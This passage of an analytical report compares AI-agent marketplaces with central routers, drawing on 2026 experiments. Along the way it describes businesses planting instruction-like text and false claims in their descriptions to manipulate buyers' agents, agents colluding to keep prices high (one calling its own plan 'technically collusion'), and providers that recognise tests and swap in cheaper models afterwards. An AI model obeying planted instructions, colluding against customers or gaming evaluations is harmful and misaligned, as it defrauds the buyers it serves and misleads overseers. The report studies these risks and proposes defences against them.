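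Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When the number of results rose from three to 100, customers' gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its choices. A dishonest operator could exploit this by filling the list with useless offers.

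The agents also favoured whoever replied first. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time, and rarely accepted the third. Even GPT-4.1, in the market where it compared offers most, took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would then compete on speed instead of quality or price. If the three businesses were identical, as they were in a related test of list order, the customer lost nothing by taking the first offer, and the test shows a habit that could harm customers, not actual harm.

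Some businesses then tried to manipulate the agents through their descriptions. They claimed false credentials, invented satisfied customers, spread fear about competitors, or planted text that looked like instructions to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the most forceful planted instructions won a restaurant an average of 1.6 of three possible payments from Gemini. Planted instructions often won every payment from GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. False credentials and invented customers also worked well on the two small models.

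These models are about a year old, and newer ones may resist the same tricks. But Bansal and colleagues wrote the tricks in advance, and the businesses never learned from failure. A real provider could keep rewriting its description until sales rose. Buyers who use small models to save money would probably be the easiest targets.

### One seller under many names

An operator can also distort the market by pretending to be several independent parties. One way is to place a shill bid, which is a seller's secret bid on its own goods to raise the price. Suppose the search agent's operator enters a fake writer in a second-price auction for the searched question. If the fake writer bids $0.89, A still wins but pays $0.89 instead of $0.85.

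This is risky because the operator doesn't know A's value. If the fake writer bids $0.91, it wins, and the operator loses a sale at $0.85. Unless the operator can sell the question again, its shill bids must stay below A's value about 96% of the time to be profitable. In a first-price auction, A pays its own bid, so a losing shill bid has no immediate effect. But if the market publishes past bids, A may think it has a strong rival and bid more next time.

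Fake reviews can be very cheap. A provider that buys its own service gets the money back and loses only the fee on each purchase. If the fee is one cent, 1,000 purchases with glowing reviews cost $10. Accepting reviews only from paying customers therefore gives a marketplace little protection against fake reviews when fees are this low.

Karten and colleagues tested the use of false names in a second market, where 12 sellers offered used cars to 12 buyers over 50 rounds. In different runs, one dishonest operator controlled none, three, six or nine of the sellers. It sold only poor cars but advertised them as better ones, and it wrote in a different style under each name. A poor car was worth $5,000, so a buyer who paid $30,000 for one lost $25,000.

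Buyers rated their purchases, and a seller's reputation was its share of favourable votes among the last ten. If the reputation fell below 0.3, the operator dropped the name and started a new one, which began with a reputation of 0.8. Each buyer saw up to five listings at a time.

With three false sellers, the operator received less than 5% of revenue. With nine, it controlled 75% of sellers but received only 10% to 17% of revenue, depending on the buyers' model, so buyers avoided most of the bad cars. Trade also fell, from about ten bids per round with three false sellers to six with nine. Some of this fall was inevitable, because each false seller replaced an honest one, leaving fewer good cars to buy. In a real attack, the honest sellers would still be there, but buyers would have to find them among the fakes.

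The false sellers' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, while those of honest sellers stayed close to 1.0. Buyers made only limited use of this difference. Instructing buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller reputation cut the operator's share of revenue by about 30% in a market with six false sellers, and brought buyers from heavy losses to nearly breaking even.

Training helped less, raising the share of false sellers that a small model identified from 88% to 92%. During training, the model bought from honest sellers only 17% to 33% of the time, so some of its safety came from turning down good cars.

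### What the defences give up

Keeping bids secret makes cheating on a cartel harder to punish. If B breaks its agreement with A, A knows it was B because there are only two writers. With 20 writers and secret bids, A would know only that another writer had taken A's turn. Opening all the bids together after a deadline would also remove the advantage of replying first.

But secrecy hides the price signals that Hayek's argument depends on. If search becomes scarce, providers outside the auction can't see its price rise. A market could publish a daily average instead of individual bids, which would give outsiders some of this information while making it harder for colluding providers to spot one that undercuts the rest. Secrecy might reduce collusion less among language models than among Q-learning programs, if the models keep prices high because they price cautiously and not because rivals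 punish price cuts.

Identity checks make shill bids and fake reviews more expensive by tying every name to a verified owner. They also cost honest providers money and reduce their privacy, and a determined operator can still pay other people to lend their names. The checks don't stop real companies from forming a cartel, and may even help its members watch each other by showing who made each bid.

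If providers must put down a deposit that they lose for fraud, cheating and then abandoning a new name costs them money. Suppose a dishonest writer sells reports for $0.80 that cost it $0.05 to produce, and ten buyers pay before it is caught. Its profit is $7.50, so the deposit has to be larger than that to make the fraud unprofitable. An honest provider selling queries at 14 cents each would need about 54 queries to bring in $7.50, so the deposit could discourage a newcomer that isn't sure of finding customers. Wrong rulings would also cost honest providers money, as they would with warranties.

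One advantage of randomly auditing AI agents rather than people is that agents often write down their plans. In its notes, Fable 5 described its own proposal as "technically collusion". But a search for suspicious words would miss a lot. In Fish's experiment, only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, although prices were high throughout. Audits of plans also require operators to reveal how their agents work, and operators might respond by choosing agents that write less down. Auditing prices would avoid both problems, but auditors would have to distinguish a cartel from a rise in costs.

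Instructions are cheaper than audits. In the coffee market that Sugiura and colleagues studied, one sentence about audits or fraud in the agents' instructions stopped the inflated trades. But each operator writes its own agent's instructions, and an operator that profits from high prices has little reason to include that sentence.

An in-house rival can save a chain when only one buyer is left. It also limits what a cartel can take, without anyone having to prove misconduct. If the platform bids $0.45 for its own writer, A and B can't win by bidding $0.04. They still keep everything above $0.45, so a weaker in-house writer offers less protection. The platform can also see the bids of the providers it competes with, and it has to pay for a writer that may rarely win.

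Where many providers can do the same job, secret bids and a decent in-house writer together seem the most useful defence against cartels, because neither requires judging anyone's intentions. False names need a different remedy, and I expect small deposits to do less harm than strict identity checks when purchases cost only a few cents.

### Is a central router harder to game?

Providers can't rig an auction if a central router assigns work without taking bids. If one company owns all the providers, their agents have no separate owners to enrich by forming a cartel. But a router that buys from independent providers still pays their posted prices, and Fish's experiment was about posted prices. If two providers both keep their prices high, the router will pay more, as any other buyer would.

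Providers can also game the router's records. A provider that recognises a test can use an expensive model for it and a cheap one for ordinary work. If the router gives each newcomer three trial tasks, an operator with 100 names gets 300 tasks before building any record. The router can reduce both problems by checking ordinary work at random and limiting the total number of trials for newcomers. The router's shared record of failures could also help expose names that belong to the same operator.

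A router built on a language model also reads providers' descriptions, so one successful trick can redirect every buyer's work. Suppose a planted instruction has a 10% chance of fooling either a buyer's agent or a router. Among 1,000 buyers whose agents err independently, it would fool about 100. A router shared by all 1,000 would probably resist it, but a provider that kept trying different versions would need to succeed only once to redirect everyone's work. Separate agents offer less protection than this suggests, because many buyers use the same model and their agents would be fooled together.

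Whoever runs the router can also favour their own providers or accept payment from others for sending them work. An auctioneer can cheat in similar ways, but an auction has a stated rule for choosing the winner, so an auditor who has the bids can check whether the rule was followed. If routing depends on judgement instead, a provider that loses work may be unable to tell favouritism from an honest assessment that a competitor was better.

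## Markets and central managers compared in trials

Several experiments in 2026 gave the same tasks to a market of AI agents and to a central manager or a single strong model. In MarketBench, the market and a router solved about the same number of programming tasks. Other trials report clearer wins for the market, but the market usually had an advantage its opponent lacked, such as a second attempt or a period of training.

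### A manager that cost four times as much

Krishnan, who co-wrote MarketBench, tested the common practice of putting one strong model in charge of others. Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek* describes the 15 tasks he wrote by hand: five in coding, five in reasoning and five in synthesis, which required weighing material without omitting anything important.

The trial compared three arrangements. In the first, a strong model worked alone. In the second, a manager split each task among three workers, collected their answers, looked for flaws and revised the result. In the third, a market, three models bid for each task. The system picked a winner, judged its answer and updated its reputation, and another model could try if the answer failed.

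| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Score on reasoning tasks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 7.2 | 7.1 | $1.34 |
| One model alone | 7.2 | 5.1 | $1.69 |
| Manager and workers | 6.7 | 5.2 | $5.33 |

The market beat the manager only because of the reasoning tasks. If every task counted equally, these averages imply that the single model scored about 8.3 on the other ten tasks, the manager 7.5 and the market 7.3. The reasoning task that mattered most was a probability problem (answer 10/33) that only the market ever got right. If a right answer scored 10 and a wrong one zero, that problem alone could account for the market's two-point lead over the single model on reasoning.

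Krishnan credits this to retries, which let another model take over after a wrong first answer, and not to the bidding, which he considers bad. Of the 15 coding runs, GPT-5.2 got nine, Claude Opus got two, and no model took the other four. An unfilled run costs very little, so those four probably lowered the market's total cost as well as its score.

The manager did best on a coding task that involved cleaning up an existing program, where different workers could handle the code for validating orders, applying discounts and assembling the result. Most of the other coding tasks needed one consistent design, and the single model did better on those. A manager has to divide the work correctly and then combine the results, and a mistake in either step can spoil the outcome even if every worker does well.

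This manager also paid for tasks to be split, criticized and revised even when they didn't need it. A manager that could give a whole task to one worker would have cost less. The result is therefore evidence against delegating everything by default, but much weaker evidence against having a central program choose who does the work. Krishnan warns that the sample is small.

He also points out that a model starts each job in much the same state, whereas people bring knowledge from their own lives. On his account, the market in this trial therefore had little private information to reveal. He expects markets to become more useful as models accumulate memories and keep learning.

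Retrying failed tasks and using different models can improve results without prices. Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks, and a judge can tell when it has failed. If a second attempt by the same model solves a fifth of the failures, the total rises to 68%. If a different model solves two fifths of them instead, the total rises to 76%. A market that scored 76% would beat one attempt by the first model by 16 points, but so would a fixed rule that always sent failures to the second model.

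### Plans as bids

In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) controlled the number of attempts better. They tested four agents built on Qwen3 models of different sizes on 753 search and coding tasks that take a human expert between a few seconds and an hour. On the easiest tasks, the smallest agent's success rate was about 90% of the largest agent's. On the hardest, it was 25% of the largest agent's in search and 17% in coding. Choosing the right agent for each task could therefore save money, but only if the system could recognise the hard tasks in advance.

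Each agent bids by writing a short plan for the task. All four agents then mark every plan from 0 to 5, including their own. A central formula gives each plan a score,

score = w₁ × token price × plan length − (w₂ × entropy + weighted sum of the four marks),

and the agent with the lowest score does the task. Entropy measures how unpredictable the plan's wording was to the model that wrote it, which the researchers treat as a sign of how much information the plan contains. They use a plan's length to predict how much computing the whole job will need, and they chose the weights using a separate set of training tasks.

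If an expensive agent wins, the cheaper ones see winning and losing plans from similar past tasks and may submit better plans. Only the final winner carries out its plan, so every task gets one full attempt.

The table compares the auction with the largest agent and with four routers. Prices are averages per million tokens.

| Method | Search: correct | Search: price | Coding: correct | Coding: price |
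|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest agent alone | 63.8% | $0.36 | 58.4% | $0.36 |
| Auction | 67.3% | $0.21 | 61.1% | $0.27 |
| Auction without past plans | 66.4% | $0.24 | 59.9% | $0.27 |
| Router using results on similar tasks | 62.4% | $0.32 | 50.1% | $0.11 |
| Router predicting cost and accuracy | 61.3% | $0.28 | 57.1% | $0.31 |
| Router predicting the best agent | 63.0% | $0.33 | 58.4% | $0.36 |
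| Agents tried in turn until a checker accepts | 61.0% | $0.51 | 50.4% | $0.57 |

The auction beat the largest agent on both kinds of task while using cheaper models. The planning and marking added less than 1% to the computing cost. The savings are less certain than they appear in the table, which gives the price per token but not the number of tokens each job used. This probably matters little, since the larger agents didn't consistently finish hard tasks with fewer tokens. The costs also leave out tools such as web searches.

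The three routers that chose in advance used only the task description, while the auction used four plans and 16 marks. The trial therefore shows that a plan helps predict which agent will succeed. It doesn't test prices, because agents couldn't offer to work for less and didn't earn or lose anything. Alazraki and colleagues describe their scoring rule as centralised, and Fradkin and Krishnan say that strategy auctions are "not a literal market mechanism" because the agents don't price their own chances and costs. In this report's terms, the system is a central router that collects plans before choosing an agent.

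The strongest model also contributed more than its share of finished tasks suggests. Alazraki and colleagues estimated each agent's contribution by running the system with different combinations of agents. On the hardest coding tasks, the largest agent accounted for 66% of the total contribution without past plans and 30% with them. Part of its contribution came from scoring the other agents' plans, so a buyer who used only the small agents would lose that scoring as well as the largest agent's own work on tasks.

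The group could beat its best member because its agents worked in different ways. The largest agent sometimes answered from memory instead of searching, or skipped simple checks, while the smaller ones relied more on their tools. These habits were often visible in the plans.

The smallest agent's share of the search tasks rose from 3.7% early in the test to 11.1% by the end, as it saw more examples of winning plans. In a real market, providers paid for winning could use the same examples to write plans that the judges rate highly and then do cheaper work, which the agents in this trial had no reason to do.

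### Contractors who keep their costs private

*Markets, Not Planners* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does use prices. As Gemp and colleagues describe it, agents compete to supply a task, and the winning contractor can hold further auctions to subcontract parts of it. Suppose a contractor wins an auction to produce a report for $0.40, then pays subcontractors $0.12 for the search and $0.08 for the writing. That leaves $0.20 for its own costs and profit. Another contractor that knows a cheaper way to divide the work can ask for less and win.

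Each participant estimates only its own costs, and a single central model estimates the value of the work. This division makes some sense, because an operator knows things about its costs that no outsider does, while models judge their own chances of success badly. But the central model must then judge quality, and its mistakes affect every auction.

This kind of central judgement can also make up a large share of the cost. In Gemp and colleagues' test on news questions, the assessor that rated the agents accounted for nearly half of the market's cost. A comparison that counted only the agents' own work would therefore understate the total by nearly half.

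### Economy of Minds

*Economy of Minds* applies Baum's Hayek machine to language models. All the agents in a society usually run on the same model and differ in their prompts, which specify when to act and what to do. Only agents that judge themselves suited to the situation enter each auction. As in Baum's system, each winner pays the previous winner, and rich agents produce altered copies of themselves.

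Agents also pay rent between tasks. When an agent goes bankrupt, a corrected version of its prompt may replace it. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports that the societies tested so far had 10 to 17 agents.

The system permanently sets each agent's bid just above the highest rival bid when the agent first competes. If the rivals bid 10 and 12, the newcomer's bid might be set at 12.1, which guarantees it one chance to act. It becomes rich if acting brings in an average of 15, and goes bankrupt if acting brings in 9. The paper proves that in any situation that keeps recurring, the highest surviving bid ends up close to what the best available agent is worth there. The proof assumes that payoffs are stable and that good newcomers keep arriving.

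Most of the tests restricted each agent, for example to one tool or to very short answers, and compared the society with unrestricted agents.

| Field | Society | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, correct answers | 57.0% best, 43.9% average | One agent: 51.9% |
| Financial research, correct answers | 60.0% after training | One agent: 45.0%; agents that debate: 50.0% |
| Scientific research, correct answers | 20.0% best, 8.5% average | Self-improving agents: 5.0% best, 1.8% average |
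| Chip design, energy × time (lower is better) | 39.3 | One agent: 43.1 |
| Moving data between clouds, cost | $657 best, $673 average | Self-improving coding agent: $930 |

The mathematics result is weaker than the headline figure of 57.0% suggests. That figure is the society's best result, and its average was eight points below the single agent's score. The average may understate the finished society's performance because it may include results from early in training, but the best result overstates it. The finance and science tests had only 20 questions each, so the finance scores of 60% and 45% represent 12 and nine correct answers.

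The data-transfer result is more convincing. The task was to improve a program that sends data between regions. The starting program's cost was about $1,035, according to the *Economy of Minds* project page. The society's best program cut this by 37%, compared with 10% for the coding agent. A group of agents that made as many attempts as the society but didn't evolve only reduced the cost to $999, so repeated attempts can't explain most of the gain.

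None of these comparisons includes a manager that assigns work among the same agents, although *Economy of Minds* presents the market as an alternative to one. The computing budgets also differed. The society learned from practice tasks before the test, while the single agent in mathematics and finance did not. Every agent in the society also called the model to decide whether to enter each auction, which could add 15 calls per step of work with 15 agents. John reports that the researchers plan to use equal computing budgets to compare a society with a stronger model, and with a single model that gets more computing per problem.

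### Selected by profit, or seeking it

Gemp and colleagues object that the agents in *Economy of Minds* "are not economic actors". Which agents survive depends on money, but no agent tries to make any. A provider seeking profit would bid less for a hard task than for an easy one. An agent whose bid is fixed at 12 bids 12 for every task it enters, so only its decision to enter provides new information.

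The researchers also switched off all payments during testing. The highest fixed bid still won each auction, so the bids ranked the agents by priority. A central program with the same agents ranked in the same order would make the same choices at every step. Any advantage from prices must therefore come during training, when payments decide which agents survive and reproduce.

The researchers tested this in finance by removing parts of the system. These figures are average scores:

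| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% |
| Without copies of rich agents | 33.5% |
| Without replacements for failed agents | 26.0% |
| One unrestricted agent | 45.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered the score by 4.5 points, or about one question in 20, which still left it slightly above the single agent's. Removing either of the two ways of creating new agents lowered it by at least 19 points. Most of the gain in this test therefore seems to come from selecting and rewriting prompts. Payments may help choose which prompts to keep, but an ordinary score for each agent might do the same.

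In the science test, descendants of one agent accounted for nine of the 11 successful training tasks. Through selection, their prompt grew from four general instructions to eight specific ones, such as comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns before calculating. Once such a prompt exists, a manager can give it to its own workers without using a market.

Selection also kept the agents specialised. When the researchers added an agent that had every tool for financial research, it multiplied briefly and then fell back to a single copy, while some specialists grew to between five and eight copies. This is modest evidence that a market needn't end up dominated by one general agent, at least when all the agents run on the same model.

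In *Market Incentivization for Theorem Proving with LLM Agents*, Constantine, Pan and Ganesh apply a similar method to mathematical proofs. Their preliminary work examines whether selection through profits and losses makes the agents more profitable, which is a different question from whether a market would prove more theorems than a manager with the same agents.

### A trial that would isolate prices

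A fair trial would give the market and the central manager the same models, tools, past results and number of attempts. Both would also have the same total budget to cover bidding, judging and training. If the market has an assessor that rates agents or a judge that rejects bad answers, the manager should have one too.

The providers must also have information that the manager lacks, which an experimenter can arrange. Suppose two providers do equally good work, and each provider's cost for each task is equally likely to be $0.05 or $0.15, independently of the other's. Each provider sees only its own cost, and the manager sees neither.

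A router that has only the average costs can do no better than picking at random, and the work costs $0.10 on average. If it could always choose the cheaper provider, the work would cost $0.15 only when both were expensive, which happens a quarter of the time, and $0.05 otherwise. The average would fall to 0.25 × $0.15 + 0.75 × $0.05 = $0.075.

The router could also ask the providers for their costs and pay the winner a fixed $0.20. If they answered honestly, the router could pick the cheaper one, and the work would cost $0.075. But profit-seeking providers would both claim a cost of $0.05 to get the job, so the router would again pick at random, and the work would cost $0.10.

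In an auction where the lowest bidder wins and receives the other's bid, both providers do best to state their true costs. The work then costs $0.075 even if the providers care only about profit. The trial should therefore include four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Honest providers | Profit-seeking providers |
|---|---|---|
| Router knows only average costs | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Router sees actual costs | $0.075 | $0.075 |
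| Router asks, then pays a fixed fee | $0.075 | $0.10 |
| Auction | $0.075 | $0.075 |

In this example, prices account for the difference of 2.5 cents per task between asking profit-seeking providers and holding an auction among them. With honest providers there is no difference, so a company that can trust its own agents needs only to ask them. The auction is worthwhile only if it costs less than 2.5 cents more per task to run than the router. The comparison should count the providers' actual costs, not what the buyer pays them.

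The trial would also need far more tasks than most of these experiments used. If success rates are near 50% and each arrangement gets different tasks, the trial would need about 1,600 tasks per arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. Giving every arrangement the same tasks would reduce this number, but 15 or 20 would still be too few.
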